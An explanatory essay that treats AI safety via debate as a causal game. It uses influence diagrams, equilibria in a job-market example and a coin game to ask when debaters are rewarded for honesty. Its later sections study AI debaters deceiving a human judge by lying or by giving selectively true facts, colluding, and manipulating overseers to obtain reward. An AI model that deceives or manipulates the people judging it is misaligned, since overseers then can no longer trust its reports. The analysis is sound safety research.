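# AI safety via debate as a causal game with a human judge

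## How debate works and how influence diagrams describe games

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to give true and useful answers that people cannot easily check. Two systems, the debaters, argue in front of a judge, who is a human or a model standing in for one. The judge picks a winner, and the verdict sets each debater's reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

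Each debater's reward depends on the judge's verdict, not directly on the truth, so the method works only when a debater does better by arguing honestly than by misleading the judge. One way to study when that holds is to draw the debate as a causal game, a graph that shows what each player decides, what each player sees, and what determines each player's reward.

### Why train systems by debate

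Training an AI system to do what people want usually requires people to supply the training signal. For some tasks, such as labelling a picture, they can demonstrate the right behaviour. For others, such as Irving and colleagues' example of a robot doing a backflip, they can't perform the task but can recognise a good performance. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. Developers could train a second system to point out flaws, but its criticism may also be flawed or hard to assess. In debate, the systems keep criticising each other until the dispute comes down to something the person can decide.

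Some answers also take too long to check. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of asking a system how best to solve climate change, where the aim is a healthy climate in a hundred years. The user could follow the advice for a century and then decide whether to reward the system, but that is far too slow for training, and bad advice would do a great deal of damage in the meantime. A debate about the advice produces a reward immediately, though the winning answer may still be wrong.

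### The protocol

In its simplest version the game runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning. Since one wins exactly when the other loses, the game is zero-sum.

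The judge works from instructions in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Both before and after Alice's objection, the judge might have felt sure of the answer while missing a fact that mattered. The exchange continues until one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind and resigns.

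This debate leaves out a lot, including the beaches, the average temperatures and the case for Hawaii. All the possible arguments and replies form a huge tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. The hope is that strong opponents choose the path that matters. This explains a rule that would be odd in a debate between people. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway through and says Hawaii is better still, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Likewise, to win, a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of its opponent's arguments, even if the opponent made several. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges will find this unintuitive and keep believing an emotionally convincing argument after another argument by the same debater has been refuted.

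Unlike in a trial or a school debating contest, the debaters choose which answers to defend, and both can defend the same answer if they think it correct. No player earns its reward specifically for fooling the judge, but a debater may lie as part of its strategy.

The reward is zero-sum because the method needs each debater to gain from exposing the other's false statements. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both behave honestly, but rejected the idea because the designers have no prior definition of honesty to test against. Two debaters with a shared interest could therefore collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

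Training uses self-play, in which a system improves by competing against a copy of itself. Programs have reached superhuman strength at Go this way, and the proposal repeatedly compares debate to Go. A novice can't tell whether a strong program's move is good, but can count the score if a second copy of the program answers the move and the two play to the end. Self-play also keeps the debaters evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute.

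Two practical points affect what any model of debate has to represent. First, human time is scarce, so Irving and colleagues expect a model that predicts human verdicts to judge most training debates. Second, debate is a training method, so once training is over, a system can simply state its answer without an opponent or judge.

### The central claim

The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They do not prove this claim, and they write that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Their paper does contain a theorem drawn from computational complexity, but it concerns debaters with unlimited computing power, and they describe such arguments only as analogies.

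If the claim is true, further hopes become reasonable, and the most important concerns equilibrium. A policy specifies what a player chooses, or the probability of each choice, for everything the player may observe. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. A game can have several Nash equilibria, and the players may behave quite differently in each.

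Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of debate, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play can find something close to an equilibrium and stay there. They describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to rebut lies because they no longer meet any, so that a debater who starts lying again wins.

The paper's one reported experiment used images instead of language. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. One debater had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels picked at random. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of games.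 That fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater could change its answer during the game.

So honesty had an advantage, and its size depended heavily on a detail of the rules. But the debaters could only choose which real pixels to reveal. A debater arguing in words can also make false claims, and the experiment gives no evidence of how well a human judge would catch them.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a human judge may decide wrongly. Suppose Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, and people tend to rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion. OpenAI's announcement from the same year, *AI safety via debate* (2018), says that there is no guarantee of optimal play or correct statements, and that humans might be poor judges.

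### Influence diagrams

The central claim is about incentives, and an influence diagram is a way of drawing incentives. It builds on the Bayesian network, a graph in which every node is a variable and an arrow from one node to another makes the first a "parent" of the second. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the values of its parents. An influence diagram has three types of node:

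- A chance node is an ordinary variable of this sort, whose value nature settles.
- A decision node is a variable whose value an agent chooses. It comes without probabilities, because the agent's choice is what the analysis has to work out.
- A utility node holds a number that measures how well the agent has done. Its value follows from its parents.

In drawings chance nodes are circles or ovals, decision nodes are squares or rectangles, and utility nodes are diamonds.

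An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value depends on the parent. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the parent's value when it chooses. Everitt and colleagues call this second kind of arrow an information link and draw it as a dotted line. Leaving one out is a substantive assumption, because the agent then can't base its choice on that variable.

Once the agent has a policy, the decision node has probabilities like any other node, and the whole diagram is an ordinary Bayesian network. The agent's expected utility is the average of its utility over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An optimal policy maximizes this average.

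*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) uses a job market as its running example. A worker, who knows whether they are hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job. It has information on whether the worker has a degree, but not on the worker's temperament. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working or 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. In the table, each pair gives the worker's payoff and then the firm's.

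| Temperament | Degree | Firm offers a job | Firm rejects the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Yes | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working | No | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy | Yes | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy | No | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The firm's decision can be modelled on its own by assuming that half of all workers are hard-working, that hard workers always study and that lazy ones never do. Temperament and degree are then both chance nodes, with an arrow from temperament to degree. The hiring decision has one information link, from the degree. The firm's utility has arrows from temperament and from the hiring decision. Hammond and colleagues do not single out this case, but under their payoffs the firm's best policy is to hire only graduates. This gives it a utility of 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an expected utility of 1.5. Hiring everybody would give it an expected utility of 0.5.

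### Games with several agents

The firm's policy is sensible only if the worker can't respond to it. A lazy worker gets 0 without a degree and 3 with one, so they go to university too, and the degree no longer identifies hard workers. The one-agent diagram can't represent this response because it treats the worker's behaviour as fixed.

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) extends influence diagrams to multiple agents. In a multi-agent influence diagram, each decision node and each utility node belongs to a particular agent. In the job market, the degree becomes the worker's decision, with an information link from temperament. The worker also gains a utility node, with arrows from temperament, degree and hiring decision. There is still no link from temperament to the hiring decision, so the employer must decide without observing the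 worker's temperament.

Write t for temperament, d₁ for the worker's choice and d₂ for the firm's, with π₁ and π₂ for their policies. The probability of any course of events is a product with one factor for each node:

P(t, d₁, d₂) = P(t) × π₁(d₁ | t) × π₂(d₂ | d₁)

Multiplying each such probability by the worker's payoff and adding up the results gives the worker's expected utility. The firm's works the same way. With equal numbers of hard-working and lazy workers, Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of Nash equilibrium:

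- *Nobody studies.* The firm hires people without degrees. It could treat a graduate in any way at all, since no graduate ever applies. The worker's expected utility is 5.
- *Some hard workers study.* Hard workers go to university half the time and lazy ones never do. The firm hires every graduate and four in five of the others. A hard worker then gets 4 on average either way and has no reason to change. The worker's expected utility is 4.
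- *Everybody studies.* The firm hires graduates, and would hire a non-graduate with probability at most 3/5. A lazy worker gets 3 by studying and could expect no more than 3 by not studying. The worker's expected utility, averaged over the two temperaments, is 3.5.

A degree proves that its holder is hard-working if some hard workers study and nobody else does, but it is no evidence if everybody studies. To interpret a degree, the firm therefore needs to know the worker's policy as well as the worker's choice. Koller and Milch (2001), in an earlier paper of the same title, generalize this dependence by saying that one decision strategically relies on another when the best rule for the first can change with the rule that governs the second. They illustrate this with a card game in which one player sees a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet.

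Koller and Milch wrote long before anyone proposed AI safety via debate, but their point also applies to a judge who sees the debaters' statements and not the facts behind them. How strongly a statement supports a claim depends on how the debater chooses what to state.

### What an intervention adds to a prediction

Given the agents' policies, a multi-agent influence diagram yields the probability of one thing after another is observed. It may not show what would happen under an intervention, because arrows between chance nodes may represent only correlation. An intervention sets a variable's value from outside, which deletes all the arrows into that variable and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, a tutorial on combining causality with game theory, treat this focus on intervention as the key difference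 between causal and associative models. Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as a multi-agent influence diagram that remains a correct causal model whatever policies the agents adopt.

In the equilibrium where some hard workers study, an observer who learns that a worker went to university knows that the worker is hard-working, so the expected utility is 5 − 1 = 4. If an outside authority instead forces the worker to go, the arrow from temperament to degree disappears, and the worker is as likely to be lazy as hard-working. The firm still hires the worker because it sees the degree and doesn't know about the coercion, so the expected utility is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. The worker has a degree and a job in both cases, but the expected utilities differ because a choice is evidence about its usual causes only when it isn't forced.

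Because the game has several equilibria, a query can have several answers. An analyst who observes that the worker has a degree can rule out the equilibrium in which nobody studies, so the worker's expected utility is either 3.5 or 4. If the worker is forced to get a degree, the analyst can't rule out any equilibrium. In the one where nobody studies, the firm's policy towards graduates is arbitrary, but it now affects the worker's utility, which is −1.5 in expectation if the firm never hires graduates. Hammond and colleagues list −1.5 and 3.5 as the possible values when the degree is forced. Every value in between is also possible, since the firm may hire graduates with any probability in that equilibrium.

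All this assumes that the agents keep their policies. Hammond and colleagues call such an intervention post-policy. In a pre-policy intervention, the agents know about the change before they choose their policies. Suppose a lottery sends workers to university with probability one half, regardless of temperament, and the firm knows this. A degree then carries no information, the firm does best by hiring everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. If the firm instead doesn't know about the lottery and is playing the equilibrium in which nobody studies and it rejects all graduates, the worker's expected payoff is only 1.75.

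Hammond and colleagues draw this distinction for games in general. In debate, changing the rules before training would be a pre-policy intervention, to which the debaters adapt, and altering a statement in a debate between trained systems would be a post-policy one. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses pre-policy interventions to steer a group of learning agents towards an outcome that the designer wants.

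Counterfactual questions, such as how a worker who did not study would have fared had they studied, require a more detailed model. Answering one means combining evidence about what happened with an intervention that changes part of it. Hammond and colleagues do this with a structural causal game, in which separate noise variables supply all the randomness and deterministic functions set every other variable. When an agent randomises, many different functions produce the same probabilities, and the choice among them can change the answer.

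Applying any of these diagrams to a trained AI system also assumes that the system behaves like an agent maximising the utility in the graph. Everitt and colleagues call this utility "a kind of fiction." After training, a system's parameters may be frozen and it receives no reward, but it may still act as if it were pursuing the reward it had in training. They defend the assumption because it predicts behaviour well, and they expect it to fit more advanced systems even better. They also concede that it leaves out some concerns, such as limited rationality. Debate depends on this assumption more than most methods do, because the trained system eventually answers questions without an opponent or a judge.

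## The published causal diagram of debate

Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper draws the main proposals for safe general AI in one notation, so that readers can compare what each system optimises and the causal assumptions each proposal makes. Its diagram of debate has a question Q, statements A by each of the two systems, a judgment J, and a reward R for each system. The statements are decision nodes and the rewards are utility nodes. Q and J are chance nodes, so only the two debaters count as agents.

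The rules that Irving and colleagues laid down for debate determine how these variables depend on one another. In the shortest possible debate, one system makes a statement A¹ and the other replies with A². The rules then call for these arrows:

| Arrow | Type | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Q → A¹ and Q → A² | Information link | Each debater knows the question when it speaks. |
| A¹ → A² | Information link | The second debater has seen the first statement when it replies. |
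| Q → J | Causal | The judge reads the question, and a different question could lead to a different verdict. |
| A¹ → J and A² → J | Causal | Changing either statement could change the verdict. |
| J → R¹ and J → R² | Causal | The verdict sets both rewards. |

A longer debate has more decision nodes, and each new statement has information links from all the earlier ones. No arrow runs directly from a statement to a reward, so a debater can raise its reward only by changing the verdict. There is also no arrow from A² back to A¹, because the first debater must speak before seeing the reply and can only predict it.

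Other versions of debate need other arrows. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses a simultaneous format, in which debaters see only their opponent's speeches from previous turns. Two speeches in the same turn therefore have no arrow between them, but each has an arrow to the opponent's next speech. The arrow from Q to J can also change. Irving and colleagues consider questions too big for a person to take in, such as one about a ten-gigapixel image of the sky. They propose letting the debaters reveal small parts of the image, so the verdict depends on those parts rather than on the whole of Q. They treat very long answers the same way.

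### A reward that doesn't depend on the true answer

The published diagram has no node for the true answer, and the rewards depend only on the judgment. As Everitt and colleagues note, debate can therefore reward advice on the climate without waiting a century to see the outcome. It also means that the winning answer may be wrong.

The paper doesn't solve the game. It identifies no equilibrium and proves no theorem about whether a debater has an incentive to be honest. For its diagram of self-fulfilling prophecies, it cites an earlier analysis of incentives in single-action settings, but it offers no comparable analysis for debate, which has two agents and usually several actions.

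The arrows show that the verdict may depend on the statements, but not how. The same graph fits a judge who always spots a lie and one who always sides with the longer speech, though debaters would have a reason to be honest with the first and long-winded with the second. Whether debate works depends mostly on the probabilities attached to J, which the diagram doesn't specify.

### Debate and self-fulfilling prophecies

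Two other diagrams in the paper help show what kind of training signal debate provides. In supervised learning, a system learns from labeled examples, and its reward depends on how well its answer matches the label. The answer can't affect the label, so the system can increase its reward only by predicting better.

This changes if people act on the answer before anyone checks it. Suppose a system forecasts a company's share price and traders believe it. A forecast of collapse may cause the collapse, and the system then receives the full reward for accuracy. Everitt and colleagues represent such a self-fulfilling prophecy as a causal path from the system's answer, through the state of the world, to the reward.

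They don't compare this diagram with the one for debate, but the two share a pattern:

- Supervised learning: answer → reward ← label
- Self-fulfilling prophecy: answer → world state → reward, together with answer → reward
- Debate: statements → judgment → reward

In both the prophecy and the debate, the system can affect what determines its reward, which is the world state in the prophecy and the judge's verdict in the debate. Debate differs from ordinary supervised learning in this respect, even though a human supplies the training signal in both.

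The comparison also shows why the remedies for self-fulfilling prophecies don't carry over to debate. A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering system whose reward depends on what would have happened if nobody had read its answer. This removes the path from answer to world state to reward, and the system can still learn to predict. Debaters rewarded according to the verdict of a judge who hadn't read their arguments would learn nothing, because their arguments couldn't affect the reward. Debate has to let statements influence the verdict, so it relies instead on a second debater, whose statements also influence the verdict and who gains by undoing whatever the first one achieved.

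A self-fulfilling prophecy that the share price will collapse is accurate if the price does collapse, whereas a judge can be completely persuaded of something that remains false. Influence over the judge may therefore reduce accuracy more than influence over the world state, although a prophecy can do more damage to the world.

Deciding whether a debater has an incentive to influence the judge, and when that influence counts as manipulation, requires precise definitions. The 2019 paper doesn't apply such definitions to debate.

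### Choices behind the diagram

Everitt and colleagues give a test for whether a diagram is accurate. There should generally be a directed path from one variable to another exactly when an outside intervention on the first could affect the second. The diagram must also represent the dependencies between variables correctly. These requirements rule out many diagrams but leave the modeller some freedom.

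The published diagram has two agents, but self-play may use a single trained system for both roles. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, uses one symbol, A, for the agent and says that A consists of both players during training. The two views are compatible if the diagram's agents are roles, each with its own reward, but the graph then doesn't show that changing the underlying system changes both debaters at once.

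As a chance node, J has a fixed probability for each verdict given the question and the statements, however the debaters behave. A real judge might grow suspicious on learning that both debaters had practised persuasion for months. To represent a judge who adapts, the modeller could make the judge an agent, with J as a decision and a utility such as a reward for being right. The judge would then be like the firm in the job market, which has to interpret a degree without seeing the worker's temperament. *Causal Influence Diagram Latex Tutorial*, a guide to drawing these diagrams from the research group Causal Incentives, includes a two-player example with this structure. The first player sees a variable C, and the second sees only the first player's decision, even though its own utility depends on C.

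*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) recommends against treating the judge as a player and instead represents the judge as a parameter of the game that determines, among other things, the debaters' payoffs. Both this parameter and the chance node are suitable for analyzing how debaters respond to a given judge, but neither can show how a judge responds to the debaters' policies.

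Modellers also have to decide what to merge. Everitt and colleagues describe a trade-off between including detail and keeping the overall picture clear. Their diagram of reward modelling, a method in which a system learns a reward function from human feedback, omits the learned reward model for simplicity. Modellers of debate face a similar choice when a model that predicts human verdicts replaces the human judge. If the diagram only needs to show what the debaters are rewarded for, a single node J can represent the prediction. But Irving and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the predictor matches a human by showing both the same debate, and a diagram of that test needs a node for each judgment.

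Some variables can't be merged into others. In reward modelling, the user's preferences need their own node because they affect every piece of feedback and so make the pieces correlated. The same reasoning applies to a judge's prejudices, although Everitt and colleagues don't discuss that case. In a diagram of one debate, the probabilities attached to J can include the effect of a prejudice. If the same judge decides a thousand debates, each verdict is evidence about the next, and the prejudice needs a node with arrows into all the verdicts. Debaters could learn what a particular judge likes to hear in this situation, because in training they see the effects of many verdicts.

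The published diagram shows a single game, not the process of learning to play it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) took up the project of drawing safety proposals as influence diagrams, and reports that one family of them, indifference methods, was much harder to model than expected. It suggests modelling further proposals with one diagram or two, and says the two-diagram versions should show more explicitly what the machine learning system does. A second diagram would be useful for debate because the trained system answers with no J and no R, and a diagram of the training game doesn't by itself show what that system will do.

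Everitt and colleagues also warn that influence diagrams do not prominently show bounded rationality or adversarial inputs, which are serious omissions for debate. A debater with bounded rationality may read a false argument and be unable to find the flaw, but the graph has the same information link from that argument to the debater's reply as it would for a debater who sees the flaw at once. An adversarial input is one designed to make a system go wrong, such as a phrase that makes a learned judge award victory regardless of the merits. The arrow from statement to judgment is the same whether the statement contains evidence or such a phrase.

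Modellers can partly repair the first omission. Irving and colleagues remark in a footnote that limited capacity can make a game of perfect information act like one of imperfect information. A debater that can't use something it sees may behave like one that never saw it, so a modeller could weaken or delete the information link. To do this, the modeller must know in advance what the debater will fail to understand.

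### Adding the truth to the diagram

To ask whether debate favours the truth, the diagram needs a variable for the truth. Call it W, and let its value be the correct answer to Q. This node is an addition to the published diagram, which otherwise keeps its nodes and arrows. The extended graph has these new arrows:

- Q → W, because the correct answer depends on what the question is.
- W → A¹ and W → A², as information links, if the debaters know the correct answer. If they have only imperfect evidence, the links should come from that evidence instead.
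- W → J, if the truth can affect the verdict by some route other than the debaters' choice of what to say. The judge may know something about the subject, or be able to check a quotation.

There is still no arrow from W to either reward. Everitt and colleagues draw a related contrast between cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a system tries to work out what a person wants, and the reward follows directly from the person's preferences. In reward modelling, feedback data come between the preferences and the reward. Debate resembles reward modelling here, because the truth can affect the reward only through the judgment.

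The diagram also has no arrow from the statements to W. Arguing that the passport will arrive in time doesn't make it arrive. This assumption could fail for questions about the future if people act on the answer, and debate would then have the problem of self-fulfilling prophecies in addition to its other problems.

W is distinct from the output of any procedure for finding the truth. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* uses M for a computation that is "hypothesised to produce correct output" but takes too many resources to run directly, and S for the simulated human judge. Debate aims to accelerate M. If the hypothesis is wrong, debate could reproduce M's output perfectly and that output could still differ from W.

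W → J is the most important of the new arrows. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody reveals the coin. A small game with invented numbers illustrates this. Both debaters see a fair coin land, and each says "heads" or "tails". If they agree, each wins with probability 1/2. If they disagree, the judge, who hasn't seen the coin and is slightly biased towards heads, picks heads 70% of the time.

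Without an arrow from W to J, saying "heads" is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does. Against an opponent who says "heads", saying "heads" wins 50% of the time and saying "tails" wins 30%. Against an opponent who says "tails", saying "heads" wins 70% of the time and saying "tails" wins 50%. Both debaters therefore always say "heads", even though they know how the coin landed, and are right half the time. Carey, in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls an observation material if making it unobservable would reduce the attainable expected utility. By that definition the coin is immaterial here, since a debater who couldn't see it would do just as well.

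Now suppose that, when the debaters disagree, the judge gets to look at the coin with probability p and then always rules correctly. If the coin is tails, a debater who says "tails" against an opponent who says "heads" wins with probability

p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.7p

This is more than 1/2 only if p is above 2/7, or about 29%. Above that threshold, the dominant strategy is to say how the coin landed, so both debaters always do. Below it, they both keep saying "heads". A judge who could look one time in five would have some access to the truth, but the debaters' answers would be no more accurate than if the judge could never look.

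## The incentive to influence the judge, and what counts as manipulation

In the coin game, a debater who reports how the coin landed and a debater who always says "heads" both choose their words to win the verdict. To call only one of them manipulative, we need a definition that distinguishes between them. Researchers have defined incentives, intentions, manipulation and deception on causal graphs, but mostly for other settings, such as recommender systems and card games, so applying these definitions to debate takes some extra construction.

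### An incentive to change the verdict

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive as an agent's incentive to influence a variable because doing so changes the agent's utility. In one of its examples, a system chooses posts to show a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both posts and opinions affect the clicks. The system has an incentive to influence opinions if the expected number of clicks would change if the user saw the post the system actually chose but held the opinions that a different post would have produced.

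In symbols, let D be the decision, X the variable and U the utility. Write X_d for the value X would have taken if the decision had been d, and U(X_d) for the utility when X takes that value and everything else follows from the actual decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some d and under every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where both averages are conditional on what the agent observes. Side effects don't count. If the best posts also happened to make users sleepy, and sleepiness had no effect on clicks, the system would have no incentive to make anyone sleepy.

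A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. "Admits" means that at least one set of functions and probabilities compatible with the graph produces the incentive.

Everitt and colleagues prove this for graphs with a single decision, and they don't discuss debate. We can use the test here if each debater makes one statement and we fix the opponent's policy, which turns the opponent's statement into a chance node. The debater who speaks last has the path A² → J → R². The debater who speaks first has A¹ → J → R¹ and also A¹ → A² → J → R¹. The graph therefore admits an incentive for both debaters to influence the verdict, and for the first debater to influence the reply, for instance by choosing a claim that is hard to answer. It admits no incentive to influence W, the correct answer, because no statement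 affects W.

The definition is easier to apply in debate because every path from a statement to its speaker's reward passes through J, so E[U(J_d)] is the expected reward for making statement d. A debater therefore has an incentive to influence the verdict whenever some available statement would earn a lower expected reward than its best one. Such a statement exists with almost any judge who pays attention, but not with a judge who ignores the debate and tosses a coin.

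In the coin game, a debater's incentive to influence J can favor either a true or a false answer. Suppose the coin lands tails and the opponent says "heads". If p, the judge's chance of looking at the coin, is 0.2, saying "tails" wins 44% of the time and saying "heads" wins 50%, so the incentive favors the false answer. If p is 0.5, saying "tails" wins 65% of the time and saying "heads" wins 50%, so it favors the true one. If p is 2/7, both statements win half the time and the incentive disappears, even though the causal graph has the same arrows in all three cases.

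Everitt and colleagues distinguish an instrumental control incentive from value of control, which a variable has if the agent would benefit from being able to set it. The judge's prejudices before the debate have value of control because a debater would benefit from choosing them. But the debater has no instrumental control incentive on those prejudices, because its statements can't change what the judge thought beforehand.

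They also mention Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced system would try to manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward, which they interpret as an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour. In debate, that behaviour is the verdict, and the designers create the incentive deliberately.

### Incentives and intentions

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an instrumental control incentive, which depends on what optimal policies could gain or lose through a variable, from an intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. It also proves that the two notions share graphical criteria. An agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental in achieving utility.

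*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives an informal test of intention. An agent intends an outcome if it wouldn't mind choosing a different policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, one player is either strong or weak and can defend or retreat. A second player sees this choice and decides whether to attack. Weakness is rare, so the first player's best policy is to always defend, and the second player attacks only after a retreat. If the second player were certain not to attack, the first would switch to the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. The first player therefore intends to prevent an attack when it defends every time.

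A debater's reward depends only on the verdict, so if its victory were guaranteed, it would be indifferent between all its statements. Whether a debater does better by lying or by telling the truth, it therefore intends to win, relative to the other policy. The test for intention can distinguish a lying debater from a truthful one only when it applies to something more specific than the verdict, such as a particular belief of the judge's.

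### Manipulation and signalling between players

In ordinary speech, a debater influences the judge if its statement makes some verdict more or less likely. It persuades the judge if the statement does this by changing what the judge believes about the question. Manipulation usually means influence that exploits a weakness in the judge instead of giving them a reason, although people disagree about which cases count.

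Game theorists also use "manipulation" in a technical sense. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, study when a player in a multi-agent influence diagram has any reason to care which action it takes. They find four patterns, each with its own arrangement of paths. Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, present an algorithm that looks for them. For players A and B, the patterns are:

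- *Direct effect.* A's decision affects A's own utility along a path that contains no decision by anyone else.
- *Manipulation.* A's decision affects B's utility without going through B's decision, and so gives B a reason to do something that affects A's utility.
- *Signalling.* A knows something that matters to B, and chooses an action that conveys it because B's response will then be better for A.
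- *Revealing-denying.* A controls whether B gets information that matters to B, and B's response affects A's utility.

As with the incentive on J, a pattern in the graph guarantees only that the player would care under some choice of numbers. Hammond and colleagues show that causal games subsume the models behind these patterns and several definitions of intent, so modellers can study both in one framework.

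In the published diagram of debate, the judge is a chance node, J. The path from a statement through J to a reward contains no decision by anyone else, so any influence a debater has on the judge is a direct effect, whether the debater lies, states a fact or flatters. Manipulation, signalling and revealing-denying all need a second decision-maker, which here can only be the opponent. The first debater satisfies the path condition for manipulating the opponent, because its statement affects the opponent's reward through J and the opponent's reply affects the first debater's reward. But in a zero-sum game, the opponent won't choose a reply that helps the first debater if it has a better one. At most, the first debater can find a statement to which even the best reply is weak.

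We can instead model J as the judge's own decision and give the judge a utility for ruling correctly that depends only on J and W. Every path from a statement to a reward then goes through the judge's decision, so the direct effect disappears. Signalling becomes possible because the debaters know something the judge wants to know. Revealing-denying also becomes possible if debaters can show the judge evidence, such as a passage from a document or a few pixels of an image.

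The model still doesn't include manipulation of the judge, because a statement affects this judge's utility only by changing the ruling. To represent manipulation, the modeller has to add an arrow from the statement to the judge's utility. The arrow might stand for a bribe or for the pleasure of siding with a flatterer. In this technical sense, a debater doesn't manipulate a judge who cares only about being right, even by lying.

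Signalling also works only if the sender has a reason to say different things depending on what it knows, and debaters may lack such a reason. Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games*, describe a game in which an informer sees a high, medium or low card and tells a guesser which it is, truthfully or not. (A third player doesn't affect this point.) The guesser earns $30 for a correct guess. The informer earns $10, $5 or $1 if the guess is high, medium or low, whatever the card is. The informer therefore has no reason to say different things about different cards, so the guesser ignores what it says.

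A debater's reward doesn't depend directly on the truth either. But if an opponent can refute a false statement, or the judge can check it, the truth affects which statements are likely to win. If neither is possible, a judge who reasons like the guesser should ignore both debaters.

This conclusion rests on Pfeffer and Gal's assumption that players never vary their actions in response to information that makes no difference to their own utility. At least one Nash equilibrium always satisfies this assumption, but others may not. In the card game, for instance, the informer could always say "high" and the guesser could always believe it. The guesser loses nothing, since one guess is as good as another, and the informer gets $10 instead of an average of a little over $5. In debate, the assumption also excludes debaters that tell the truth when they gain nothing by it, though developers would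 like to have such debaters.

In *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, Antos and Pfeffer propose using the theory when players have private information and may have different prior beliefs. This would suit a judge who starts with different assumptions from the debaters.

### Deception

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines deception for structural causal games. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* explains that the existing definitions of belief, intention and deception in these games refer only to agents' behaviour, so an analyst can use them without first deciding whether an AI system has a mind.

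The three conditions below are a simplified adaptation for debate, not the published wording. They combine the behavioural test of intention with a common philosophical account of deception. A debater deceives the judge about a claim if:

1. the debater intentionally causes the judge to believe the claim;
2. the claim is false; and
3. the debater doesn't believe the claim itself.

Requiring intention excludes accidental misunderstandings, and requiring disbelief excludes honest mistakes. On a behavioural reading, the judge believes that a passport will arrive in time if they make the same ruling they would make after learning that it will.

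The published diagram can't represent manipulation of the judge without changes. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* follows earlier work in counting a system as an agent only if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A judge with fixed probabilities wouldn't do this, so the modeller must either turn J into a decision or add a variable for the judge's beliefs.

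The holiday debate between Alice and Bob provides test cases. Suppose an expedited passport actually takes six weeks and the trip is in three. The correct answer is then Alaska, which Alice defends. Bob defends Bali, although he knows the passport takes six weeks.

Bob lies by saying that an expedited passport takes two weeks, and the judge believes him. All three conditions hold. Bob lies because the resulting belief wins him the debate. If the judge were going to believe that the passport would arrive in time whatever Bob said, Bob would do just as well by saying something true.

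*A true but selective fact.* Bob truthfully says that the government offers an expedited passport service but leaves out the six-week wait, so the judge concludes that the passport will arrive in time. Bob chose the fact to produce that conclusion, which he knows is false, so he deceives the judge without saying anything untrue. Checking each of his statements for accuracy wouldn't catch this, so Alice has to supply the missing fact.

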